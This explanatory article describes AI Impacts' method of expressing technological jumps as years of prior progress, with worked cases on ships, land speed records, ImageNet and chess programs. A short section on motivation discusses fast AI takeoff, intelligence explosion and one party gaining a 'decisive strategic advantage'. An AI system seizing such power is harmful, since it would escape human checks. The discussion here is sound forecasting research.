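# Measuring technological jumps in years of prior progress, and how AI records compare

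## What the measure is and where it came from

Technologies mostly improve in small steps, but now and then a new device or method goes far beyond the previous best. The size of such an advance can be expressed in years. Suppose that the longest bridge in the world spans 1,000 metres, and that the longest span has grown by 10 metres a year for decades. Two years later, engineers open a bridge of 1,300 metres. At the old pace, the extra 300 metres would have taken 30 years instead of two, so the new bridge has come 28 years early.

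AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence is likely to develop, made this calculation for 38 technological trends between 2015 and 2020. The group wanted to know how often technologies jump ahead, and so how surprising it would be if AI did. Two of the trends concerned AI: the playing strength of the best chess programs, and the error rate of programs that identify objects in photographs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports no jump of more than ten years, the group's threshold for a notable jump, in either trend. The group did not measure progress in the board game Go, in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

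### Records and trends

In the bridge example, the metric (the quantity being tracked) is the length of the longest span. A record is a data point that beats every earlier value of the metric, and past records make up the trend. The prior rate is the average progress per year before the new record, here 10 metres. AI Impacts calls a record that comes ahead of its trend a "discontinuity", and the bridge is a discontinuity of 28 years.

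The figure depends on the shape of the trend. A linear trend adds the same amount each year, while an exponential trend multiplies by the same factor. If the longest span had been growing by 1 percent a year instead of by 10 metres, the 1,300-metre bridge would represent about 26 years of progress, close to the 30 years under the linear trend. The difference is much larger for a bigger leap. A 10,000-metre bridge would represent 900 years of linear progress but only about 231 years of exponential progress, because exponential growth adds more metres every year.

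Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic real example. Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015) that the power of a given weight of explosive had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times in one step. At the historical rate of doubling, that step equaled about 6,000 years of progress. Grace added that assuming linear progress would give a much larger figure.

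### Elo ratings and the ImageNet contest

Skill at chess or at recognising pictures has no physical unit, unlike bridge span or explosive power, so the two AI trends use scores.

For chess the score is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw worth half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points gives 91 percent. The same gap predicts the same expected score at every level, from beginners to the strongest programs.

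Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that chess programs had gained around fifty Elo points a year over four decades. At that rate, the best program of any year would be expected to score about 57 percent against the best of the year before, and about 95 percent against the best of ten years before. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and publishes their ratings. AI Impacts' study used the ratings from 1984 to 2018.

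ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each with a label for what it shows. From 2010 it supplied the pictures for a yearly contest in which programs had to choose among a thousand categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, which is the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among the program's five guesses. Allowing five guesses is reasonable because a photograph can show more than one thing, such as a dog on a sofa.

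In the 2012 contest, AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto, brought the error down to about 15 percent when everyone else was at about 25. In an email that Grace reprinted, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called this the "defining moment" of recent computer vision and described the whole field as stunned. AI Impacts nevertheless put AlexNet less than ten years ahead of its trend, though that trend consisted of only two years of contest results. A result can evidently stun experts without being ten years ahead of trend, at least in a field that was already moving quickly.

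### Why people concerned with AI wanted the measure

Much of the interest in jumps comes from concern about how much warning people would have. If AI improves steadily, forecasters can extrapolate from its rate of progress and the distance left to go, or watch how quickly automation replaces workers. Grace pointed out in 2015 that these indicators are much less informative if progress is abrupt. AI Impacts argued that if a large jump is likely, researchers should work on how to prepare for it or get advance notice, and spend less effort on predicting when present trends will reach human abilities.

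A jump could also concentrate power. When progress is gradual, the leading company or government usually has rivals with systems nearly as good. A sudden advance could remove that check. Grace noted in 2013 that the size of jumps bears on whether a small group could get ahead of its competitors and stay ahead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* takes up the same concern for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, and lists a "decisive strategic advantage" for one party among the outcomes that a discontinuity would favour. The group thought this outcome arguably requires a large discontinuity, so the case for planning around it is only as strong as the case for expecting a jump.

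People who worried about AI disagreed over how strong that case was. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for a sudden takeoff against the economist Robin Hanson. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side from Hanson. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration, and judged the acceleration more likely. Its main argument was that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would therefore have changed the world by the time the powerful one arrived. Even so, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

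On the other side, Grace listed several reasons people gave for expecting a jump. Software seems open to sudden gains from a single insight, and a new algorithm can be used without building a factory. Intelligent behaviour might rest on a few simple ideas. AI systems might also help improve AI faster. These are all claims about what makes AI special, and they are hard to weigh without knowing how unusual a jump would be in an ordinary technology. The history of other technologies can supply a base rate, which is how often jumps happened in comparable cases. AI Impacts meant to start from that rate and then adjust it for evidence about AI itself.

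A low base rate of jumps would not rule out every kind of sudden change. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, which yields better AI systems. Dangerous capabilities could then emerge very suddenly, even if no single advance breaks from the trend before it. The count in years is a way to detect single records that come early, not a general measure of speed.

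### From a 2013 report to 38 trends

The study grew out of the question of whether progress in algorithms "tends to be smooth or lumpy". Grace examined this question, among others, in the report on six domains, which Grace wrote in 2013 as a visiting fellow at MIRI, a Berkeley institute concerned with the long-term risks of AI. The domains were Boolean satisfiability (a standard type of logic problem), board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years.

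The curves were less smooth over short periods. In one series of Go contests, programs received a head start in stones against young human players, and a smaller head start meant a stronger program. The record fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, and at another point it did not change for three years. Part of this unevenness arose because the contest only allowed steps of two stones. Still, a trend can be regular over decades and include individual records that look odd.

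The 2013 report also shows why a common unit would help. Chess programs gained about fifty Elo points a year, Go programs about one stone, and the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits. Nobody can say whether a leap of three stones is bigger than a leap of twenty digits. Dividing each leap by the usual yearly progress in its field converts it to years, so the two can be compared with each other and with advances in bridges or bombs.

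By January 2015 Grace was using this unit for a first list of abrupt advances, which appeared on the AI Impacts blog. Nuclear weapons headed the list, and the second most interesting case was high-temperature superconductivity, where the discovery of a new class of materials in 1986 equaled something like 150 years of earlier progress. The metric was the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or carries electric current without resistance. Researchers from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, had founded AI Impacts, and the project received money from Elon Musk, as Hsu (2015) reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*.

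Good cases were hard to find, and in August 2015 AI Impacts announced rewards for examples of abrupt technological progress (Grace, 2015, *Introducing research bounties*). It offered about $50 to $500 for each good example, and said it then knew of two good examples and one moderate one. It judged size by the "number of years worth of progress at past rates", and ideally wanted more than twenty times the normal annual progress within less than a year. It also preferred broad metrics, since a sudden rise in the use of one version of one program is much less interesting than a rise across a whole category of software.

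The offer closed in November 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions through the offer, questions on Facebook and Quora, conversations, and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. They were looking for jumps, so the collection is not a random sample of technologies. They also dropped or postponed many suggestions for which they could not find usable data.

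Several people worked on the cases over the years, and their methods varied. In 2019 the group tried to make the methods more consistent across the collection. It published the main results in April 2020, when it updated its central page and Grace (2020) summarised the findings in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The primary authors were Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, separately investigated ship sizes and the time it takes to travel around the world.

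The finished study covers about 21 areas of technology and 38 trends within them. There are more trends than areas because an area can have several reasonable metrics. For example, the researchers separately tracked the tallest structure ever built and the tallest still standing. Other areas include ships, cotton gins, particle accelerators and the treatment of syphilis with penicillin. Much of the data came from secondary sources of uneven quality, and Grace expected more work to change many details but not the broad outline.

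The study included only two AI trends. Grace remarked that they had no substantial discontinuities, "but two isn't very many". Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts called recent Go programs a "particularly important" case to check, measuring playing strength in Elo points and adjusting for the hardware the programs ran on. The published study did not include Go.

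AI Impacts had also heard that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess and Go with the same method, was a discontinuity in the ability of one system to play many games, but the group had not investigated that claim either. It said that if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial discontinuity on a metric people had already been trying to improve, the group would think further jumps on the way to general AI more likely.

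## How the years are counted

The procedure that AI Impacts used to turn a new record into a number of years comes down to six steps:

1. Choose a metric, such as the length of the longest bridge span.
2. Collect the date and value of each record in that metric.
3. Decide whether the earlier records follow a linear or an exponential trend, and in which year that trend began.
4. Work out the prior rate, which is the average yearly progress from the first record of the trend to the last one before the new record.
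5. Use the prior rate to convert the new gain into years of progress.
6. Subtract the years that passed between the old record and the new one.

The researcher repeats steps 3 to 6 for each new record, because the best guess about the trend can change as records accumulate.

### The formulas

For a linear trend, the calculation is:

discontinuity = (new record − old record) / yearly gain − years elapsed

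AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old pace. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

For an exponential trend, the ratio between the two records replaces the difference:

discontinuity = log(new record / old record) / log(1 + yearly growth) − years elapsed

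Yearly growth of 1 percent goes into the formula as 0.01, and any logarithm base gives the same answer. The first part of the formula is the number of times the old record must be multiplied by the yearly growth factor to reach the new one.

The two formulas can give quite different results from the same records. Suppose the metric in the example stood at 400 units a century before it reached 600. A straight line between those points rises by two units a year, as before. An exponential curve between them grows by about 0.41 percent a year, and at that rate the step from 600 to 800 takes 71 years, which makes the discontinuity 66 years instead of 95.

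Both formulas assume that higher is better. For an error rate or a price, progress means a fall, and the researcher may also need to transform the figures before looking for a trend.

### Which records go in

AI Impacts avoided metrics in which a jump would be trivial. One of its examples was a grocery store's weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street, over the period when Grace's household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer.

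The researchers recorded the best value they were confident of at each date. If a source put a record somewhere between 10 and 12 units, they entered 10, and noted the higher figure if it was likely and made a difference to the next record. This caution can make the next jump look bigger. Suppose a metric stood at 5 units in 1859 and 10 in 1909, and someone reached 15 in 1910. The last step would be 49 years ahead of a linear trend. If the true value in 1909 was 12, the prior rate was higher and the last step smaller, so the discontinuity shrinks to about 20 years.

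Uncertain dates raise a similar problem. When the researchers knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. A late date makes the wait before that advance look longer, so its discontinuity looks smaller. It also makes the wait before the next advance look shorter, so that advance looks more sudden.

The first two records in a series also can't count as jumps, because calculating a rate of progress takes at least two earlier records. AI Impacts left out records when it suspected that earlier data was missing, since gaps can make a jump look larger than it was. Two early cotton gins, machines that separate cotton fibre from seeds, date from 1747 and 1788 and each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts warned that these figures could easily come from not knowing about other early machines.

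### How the trend sets the prior rate

AI Impacts assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. It usually treated trends that did not curve upward as linear, and tended to treat ambiguous ones as exponential. Treating ambiguous trends as exponential makes jumps look smaller, because a jump equals fewer years of prior progress on an exponential trend than on a linear one through the same first and last records.

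AI Impacts calculated the prior rate as the average progress between the first and last points of the trend. Statisticians more often fit a line to all the points, but AI Impacts considered the average a reasonable substitute because the researchers had already selected a stretch of data that looked regular. With this method, an unusual value at either end can distort the rate, however well the other records line up.

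Each new record also becomes part of the trend for the next one. Suppose the metric from the earlier example, which rose from 400 to 600 units over a century, makes three leaps of 200 units, five years apart. Linear trends give the following results.

| Year | New record | Prior rate (units per year) | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 800 | 2 | 100 | 5 | 95 years |
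| 110 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 52.5 | 5 | 47.5 years |
| 115 | 1,200 | 40 | 5 | 5 | none |

The second leap is worth about half as many years as the first because the first nearly doubled the average rate of progress. The third is worth zero years because AI Impacts generally treated two jumps in a row as a new, faster trend and measured the third record against that. It did not assume that progress would stay fast after a single jump. Under the old trend, the third leap would still have been 32 years ahead.

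This rule is a compromise between adopting the new pace after one leap, which would produce one jump in the table, and never adopting it, which would produce three. Waiting for the third point guards against mistaking one lucky advance for a lasting change of pace, but it also means that a lasting change can appear in the results as two separate jumps.

Because the elapsed years are subtracted, catching up after a standstill does not count as a jump. Suppose the longest bridge span grows by 10 metres a year for 50 years, stays the same for the next 50, and then grows by 500 metres when a new bridge opens. At the earlier rate, that gain is worth 50 years of progress, but 50 years have passed since the last record, so the discontinuity is zero.

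People at the time might well have been astonished, since half a century without a record gave them good reason to expect little progress. If the researcher included the idle years in the trend, the prior rate would fall to 5 metres a year, and the bridge would be 100 years ahead of where the trend stood the day before it opened. The rule makes sense for judging whether a technology is ahead of its old schedule, but less so for judging how much warning people had.

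### Why slow trends magnify errors

A slow prior rate is usually calculated from a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either number can change the rate greatly. The calculation divides by this rate, so the error carries over into the number of years.

Suppose a metric rises from 98 units to 100 over a century, and a new record reaches 103 a year later. The prior rate is 0.02 units a year, so the gain of three units equals 150 years of progress. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of 149 years. Now suppose the oldest measurement was wrong by one unit. If the true value was 99, the prior rate halves and the discontinuity rises to 299 years. If it was 97, the discontinuity falls to 99 years.

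The same error has little effect in a field that has progressed faster. If the metric had risen from 20 units to 100 over the century, the step to 103 would be less than three years ahead of trend. Raising or lowering the oldest value by one unit would change the result by only about 0.05 years.

AI Impacts had found and corrected enough minor errors that it expected many remained. Grace's confidence in the broad outline of the results is reasonable for leaps much larger than anything before them. That confidence is less reasonable for a small step in a slow trend, where a minor error can change the size of a jump from less than a century of prior progress to three centuries.

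### The thresholds and the word "robust"

AI Impacts called a discontinuity "substantial" if it equaled at least ten years of prior progress. Substantial discontinuities were "moderate" if they were between 10 and 100 years and "large" if they were at least 100 years. These round thresholds sort jumps by size, but they do not indicate how surprising a jump was, given how irregular the trend had been.

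A test of statistical significance would estimate how often ordinary variation alone would put a record so far ahead. It would need a model of how records scatter around their trend, which is hard to build from a few old and uneven data points. The researchers would also have to allow for having chosen the trend by eye, and for having looked at many records in many trends, because with enough records some will be ten years ahead by luck.

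AI Impacts instead had a researcher judge whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend, and called it "robust" if it did. Even a very large jump could fail this check if the earlier trend was short, sparse or erratic, since many different lines would have fitted the earlier points about equally well.

Where a trend was very ambiguous, a jump had to be larger to qualify. For example, the data on book production in Europe came at intervals of 50 or 100 years, and several points were more than a century ahead of the best-guess curve. Grace did not find this very surprising in a noisy series with such wide gaps, and judged none of these jumps robust.

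Here "robust" means only that the departure looked clear to an informed person, not that the result survives a range of assumptions. Somebody else might draw the line elsewhere. Grace thought closer attention to the details could change the list of large robust events by one or two entries, but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

### The shape of the trend: the Great Eastern

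In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship about six times larger by volume than any other ship at the time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts the ship about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 years ahead of a different curve that fits the earlier records well.

The researchers had no long series for the largest ships of every kind, so they used the Royal Navy's ships of the line, the big warships that fought in line formation, for which records began in 1637. This substitution is fairly safe, even for comparison with a civilian ship. The world's largest ship can never be smaller than the navy's largest, and in 1855 the world's largest, the liner *Persia*, was only about 4 percent bigger than the navy's. The overall record therefore started at least as high as the navy's and ended at nearly the same level,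 so it cannot have grown much faster.

The main metric was tonnage under "builder's old measurement", a formula that estimated cargo capacity from a ship's length and width. The navy's record rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43 percent a year. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, almost six times the navy's record. At 0.43 percent a year, that increase would have taken 419 years. It came three years after the 1855 record, so the discontinuity is 416 years.

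The old formula suited steamships poorly because they were longer and narrower than sailing ships. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside. The result was 407 years, so the choice between these two measures of size made little difference.

The number of years depends heavily on the curve fitted to past progress. A straight line through the same tonnage records would put the *Great Eastern* nearly 1,800 years ahead. But warships had been growing faster and faster, even in percentage terms, and AI Impacts found that their growth closely matched a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date.

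The formula was tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3), where c and d are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls along a straight line. Between 1637 and 1855 that quantity fell by about 94 percent. At the same pace it would reach zero around 1869, when the tonnage on the curve becomes infinite.

On this curve, a ship the size of the *Great Eastern* was due about 14 years after 1855. It came after three years, so it was 11 years early. By displacement, it was 13 years early. Neither figure could have been much higher, because the curve reached infinity so soon. Even a ship ten times as large would have been only about 11 years early.

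| Trend in tonnage | When a ship of this size was due | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | about the year 3645 | about 1,790 years |
| Exponential | about 2274 | 416 years |
| Hyperbolic | about 1869 | 11 years |

The navy's tonnage records support using the hyperbola. Under the usual linear and exponential trends, they contained eleven discontinuities of between 10 and 77 years. When ships are repeatedly ahead of a trend, the trend is probably the wrong shape. None of those warships was more than ten years ahead of the hyperbola.

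The hyperbola was an absurd forecast, though, because it implied an infinitely large ship by 1869. Shipbuilders didn't follow the curve for long, either. According to AI Impacts, no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length until 1899, in gross tonnage (a later measure of internal volume) until 1901, or in passenger capacity until 1913. The rest of the industry needed four or five decades to catch up, so a discontinuity of 11 years understates how far ahead of its time the ship was.

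The 416 years is how long the step to the *Great Eastern* would have taken at the average pace of 1637 to 1855. It is not a forecast of when another ship would be as big, and shipbuilding soon advanced much faster than that average. The ship was plainly a leap, and Grace judged it robust, but the size of the figure comes largely from assuming steady exponential growth.

Grace was unsure what to make of such a huge ship appearing so close to the date when the curve reached infinity, and wondered whether the forces behind the trend had pushed shipbuilders to follow the curve until they hit some limit. That limit may have been commercial, since the ship's owners never filled its cargo holds and it ran at a loss for years. AI Impacts attributed the jump to new technology and poor financial decisions.

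### The period of the trend: land speed records

The starting year can matter as much as the shape. The land speed record rose from 39 miles per hour in 1898 to 763 in 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports no discontinuity of more than ten years if one straight line covers the whole history, but four (of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years) if several shorter lines cover it.

The land speed record rose in bursts. From 1939 to the beginning of October 1964, it rose by only about 1.8 miles per hour a year. Drivers of jet-powered cars then broke it repeatedly within weeks, and from the beginning of October 1964 through 1965 it rose by 164 miles per hour a year. The first jet car to hold the record, in 1963, was not ahead of the trend.

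On 5 October 1964 the American driver Art Arfons raised the land speed record by 21 miles per hour. That was about 12 years of progress at the recent pace, but less than four years at the average pace since 1898, which was nearly six miles per hour a year. The table compares the two methods for all four discontinuities. The figures for the single line come from applying the formula to the published speeds.

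| Date of record | Speed (mph) | Gain (mph) | Against one line from 1898 | Against a shorter line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1964 | 434 | 21 | 4 years early | 12 years early |
| 13 October 1964 | 469 | 35 | 6 years early | 13 years early |
| 25 September 1997 | 714 | 81 | 2.5 years late | 25 years early |
| 15 October 1997 | 763 | 49 | 7 years early | 13 years early |

The choice of pace even determines whether the record of September 1997 was early or late. It came 14 years after the previous one, and its gain of 81 miles per hour was worth only about 11.5 years at the average pace since 1898, so by that measure the car was slightly late. But between 1965 and 1983 the record rose by only about two miles per hour a year, and at that pace the car was 25 years early.

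The table omits Craig Breedlove's famous drive of 15 October 1964, when he reached 526 miles per hour, 58 more than his own record of two days before. Against the single line, the gain was just under nine years of progress, the closest any record came to the ten-year threshold. It was not a notable jump against the shorter lines either, because the researchers had started a new, faster trend after two jumps in a row. At the pace of the previous eleven days, the gain was less than two weeks of progress.

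The shorter lines are probably closer to what people expected at the time. Someone who had watched the record rise slowly for 25 years had little reason to base a forecast on the electric and steam cars of the early 1900s. Grace thought it was arguably reasonable to expect short trends to continue when they were as well defined as these. But a short line rests on less evidence, and the researcher chooses where it begins already knowing what happened next. The line behind the 25-year figure passes through only three records, from 1965, 1970 and 1983. Grace listed land speed among the trends without a robust discontinuity.

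## The choice of scale and the length of the trend: ImageNet and chess

The biggest jumps in the two AI trends that AI Impacts measured were AlexNet's ImageNet victory in 2012 and a rise in chess ratings in 2008. AlexNet came three to six years earlier than the previous trend predicted, depending on the scale, and the chess record came four years earlier. The trend before AlexNet consisted of two contests, while the chess trend covered 23 years.

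### AlexNet on three scales

AI Impacts took its ImageNet figures from a review of the contest by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues. The lowest top-5 error was 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.8 percent in 2011 and 16.4 percent in 2012, when AlexNet won. The often-quoted figure of about 15 percent comes from a version of AlexNet trained on extra images.

The simplest calculation uses the raw error percentages. The error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet then cut it by 9.4 points. At the old pace that cut would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was 2.9 years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives this as three years, and also gives four years using the logarithm of the error and six using its reciprocal.

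On a logarithmic scale, equal proportional reductions in error count as equal progress. The winner of 2011 made 8.5 percent fewer mistakes than the winner of 2010, and AlexNet made 36 percent fewer than the winner of 2011. An error rate that falls 8.5 percent a year takes 5.1 years to fall 36 percent. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of 4.1 years.

The reciprocal of the error rate is the number of pictures a program classifies per mistake. The winners classified 3.55 pictures per mistake in 2010, 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 in 2012. AlexNet raised the number by 2.22 in 2012, compared with a rise of 0.33 the year before. That is 6.7 years of progress at the previous rate, or a discontinuity of 5.7 years after subtracting the year that passed.

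By the same arithmetic, AlexNet would have needed eleven years of progress to reach the ten-year threshold, because one year had passed.

| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | AlexNet's progress | Discontinuity | Error needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 years | below zero |
| Logarithm of error | 8.5 percent fewer mistakes | 36 percent fewer mistakes | 4.1 years | 9.7 percent |
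| Reciprocal of error | 0.33 more pictures per mistake | 2.22 more pictures per mistake | 5.7 years | 13.3 percent |

On the raw scale, no program could have reached the ten-year threshold in 2012, because even one that made no mistakes would have been only 9.75 years early. The absence of a ten-year jump on that scale is therefore not evidence about AlexNet. On the reciprocal scale, a program could have reached the threshold with an error rate about three percentage points lower than AlexNet's.

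### Why each scale might be the right one

The calculation assumes that, without a breakthrough, progress would have continued in equal yearly steps. The best scale is the one on which that assumption is closest to true, even if another scale is easier to read.

Raw error is the easiest scale to read. The computer scientist Ed Felten defended it in a comment on *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, arguing that image recognition, unlike chess, has a very clear natural measure in the error rate. That makes raw error a good way to describe a program, but the error need not fall by the same number of points each year. At 2.4 points a year, it would have reached zero within eleven years.

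AI Impacts doubted that raw error would fall in a straight line, because it expected going from 50 percent to 49 percent to be easier than going from 2 percent to 1 percent. Both steps remove one percentage point, but the first removes a fiftieth of the mistakes and the second removes half. A logarithmic scale accounts for this by treating every halving of the error as equal. It is the natural choice if each year's new ideas tend to remove a similar proportion of the remaining mistakes.

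The reciprocal of the error rate gives still more weight to progress at low error rates. Halving an error of 28 percent adds about 3.6 pictures per mistake, while halving an error of 2 percent adds 50. This scale makes sense if a program's value depends on how long it can work before somebody has to correct it. Grace similarly wrote in the 2013 report on six domains that a percentage point of accuracy in machine translation arguably adds much more to the software's usefulness at around 90 percent than at around 30.

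Changing the scale can also reverse a judgement about whether a field is speeding up or slowing down. Sarah Constantin, on the blog srconstantin, first wrote that progress in image recognition was flattening out, but later added a correction because gains in accuracy must shrink as accuracy approaches 100 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the ImageNet results from 2010 to 2016 improved roughly in a straight line, with a jump in 2012.

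That is some evidence for the logarithm, and so for the estimate that AlexNet was a four-year jump. But it comes mostly from results after AlexNet, which nobody could have used for a forecast in 2011. AI Impacts considered both the logarithm and the reciprocal plausible and did not choose between them.

The three results differ because the prior rate comes from error rates above 25 percent, while AlexNet lowered the error rate to 16.4 percent. A scale that gives more weight to improvements at low error rates makes AlexNet's gain larger relative to the previous year's gain.

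### What two contests can show

AlexNet was the first ImageNet winner with the two earlier records that AI Impacts required. Two points lie on a straight line on any scale, so the 2010 and 2011 results fit all three scales perfectly. AI Impacts called the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

The prior rate is no more certain than the shape, because it depends on a single year's change. If the 2011 winner had done slightly better or worse, with the 2010 and 2012 results unchanged, AlexNet's discontinuity would have changed as follows.

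| Winning error in 2011 | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 percent | 1.3 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 25.8 percent (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 27.0 percent | 7.8 years | 10.5 years | 14.2 years |

One more or one fewer strong team in 2011 could easily have moved the winning error by 1.2 points. If that error had been 27.0 percent, AlexNet would have been a substantial discontinuity on two of the three scales. The difference between 3 and 14 years is much greater than the difference between any two scales in the actual results.

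AlexNet can also be compared with its rivals in 2012, all of which mislabeled at least 25 percent of the pictures, according to AI Impacts. If the best rival mislabeled exactly 25 percent, the field without AlexNet had improved by only 1.6 points a year since 2010. At that slower pace, AlexNet was 5.4 years ahead of its rivals on the raw scale, 7.0 years on the logarithmic scale and 9.2 years on the reciprocal scale. If the best rival did worse, the lead was longer. AI Impacts' method does not use the rivals' results, which suggest that its estimate of three to six years may be too low.

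AlexNet's advance in the contests was four to seven times as large as the one before it, depending on the scale. The contests can't show how unusual such an advance was, because there was only one earlier yearly change to compare it with. Under the rules, AlexNet's advance amounted to less than ten years of prior progress, but this is weak evidence that image recognition progressed smoothly.

### Twenty-three years of chess ratings

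The chess trend uses the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list (the SSDF list) at the end of each year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats this trend as linear. The largest discontinuity, in 2008, equaled four years of prior progress, and AI Impacts thought it notable because progress had otherwise been very regular.

The best rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 2,935 at the end of 2007, an average gain of 57 points a year. It then jumped 303 points, to 3,238 at the end of 2008. That jump equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier pace, or 4.3 years after subtracting the year it took.

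An earlier AI Impacts page, on the likelihood of a discontinuity around artificial general intelligence, dates what is evidently the same leap to 2007 and describes it as "a bit over five years of progress". That page does not subtract the time that passed, which probably explains the difference between five years and four. The dates probably differ because the leap lies between the ratings for the end of 2007 and the end of 2008, so it can be assigned to either year.

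Four years is well below the threshold, but it stands out in a series this long. By the same calculation, no record before 2008 came more than about 1.3 years early. The largest one-year gain before then was 196 points, in 1985, and the largest between 1985 and 2008 was 134 points, in 1999.

The result also changes little with the choice of starting year. If the trend begins in 1985 instead of 1984, the average gain falls to 50 points a year and the discontinuity rises to five years. Starting in 2001 gives seven years, and the highest figure for any starting year is just over eight. A different starting year can therefore give a larger jump than AI Impacts reported, but not one of ten years. In the ImageNet trend, by contrast, changing one result by 1.2 percentage points was enough to cross the threshold.

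A long series also helps with the choice of scale. Felten pointed out that a rating system equivalent to Elo could use ratios between players' ratings instead of differences, and nicknamed it ExpElo. One version is 10^(Elo rating / 400), which turns a 400-point Elo lead into a tenfold ratio. Both systems give the same predictions about who will win, but a steady gain in Elo points becomes exponential growth in ExpElo.

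Felten preferred Elo because chess officials adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into evenly spaced classes, 200 points apart. One reader, Sami Liedes, objected that chess only ranks players from weakest to strongest, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess.

Elo and ExpElo give the same number of years if the trend has the matching shape. A linear trend in Elo and an exponential trend in ExpElo both put the 2008 record 4.3 years early. The earlier ratings rule out a linear trend in ExpElo, which would put the record 108 years early, because by 2007 that trend would make even an ordinary gain of 57 points look almost eight years early. The ImageNet trend was too short to rule out any of its three scales in this way.

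The ratings after 2008 also confirm that the 2008 record was a little over four years ahead of the old trend, because the trend took that long to catch up. The old line of 57 points a year, extended from the end of 2007, reaches about 3,219 at the end of 2012, when the leader's actual rating was 3,221.

The SSDF tested only programs and chess computers that people could buy or download. Its list therefore did not include Deep Blue, the purpose-built IBM machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the trend can't show whether Deep Blue was a jump. The leader of the list that year, HIARCS 6.0, had a rating of only 2,418. A program on the list first passed the highest human rating in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

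### New computers and Rybka

The 2008 jump had two causes. The association moved its tests to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores, and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. At the same time, Deep Rybka 3 overtook its predecessor, Rybka 2.3.1. Nobody could tell from the leader's rating alone how much of the gain came from the faster computers and how much from the better program.

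Grace used two other rating lists to separate the effects of hardware and software. CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) and CEGT (Chess Engine Grand Tournament) did not change their hardware in 2008, but both showed huge jumps at about the time the new Rybka appeared. On the CCRL list, the large jumps of 2006 and 2008 coincided with new versions of Rybka, while twelve other changes of leader are hard to see on the graph. The program must therefore have been responsible for a large part of the gain.

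The new hardware also contributed to the jump. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points when the hardware changed, and Grace observed that the SSDF jump exceeded the jumps on the other lists by roughly that amount. Subtracting 120 from the leader's 303 points leaves about 183 for Rybka.

In 2012 the top programs on the CEGT list all lost around 200 points at once, even though the previous year's software must still have been available. Grace concluded that CEGT had adjusted its methods. A change of method could also produce a false jump upward, but three separate lists are unlikely to have changed their methods at the same time. The simultaneous jumps on all three lists in 2008 are therefore good evidence that Rybka really was much stronger.

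Excluding gains from faster hardware makes the leap smaller in points, but not necessarily in years. From 2001 to 2007, every leader of the SSDF list ran on the same type of computer, a 1,200 MHz Athlon. The top rating still rose by 38 points a year, and those gains must have come almost entirely from software. At that pace, Rybka's 183-point leap represents 4.9 years of progress, or a discontinuity of 3.9 years, which is almost the same as for hardware and software combined.

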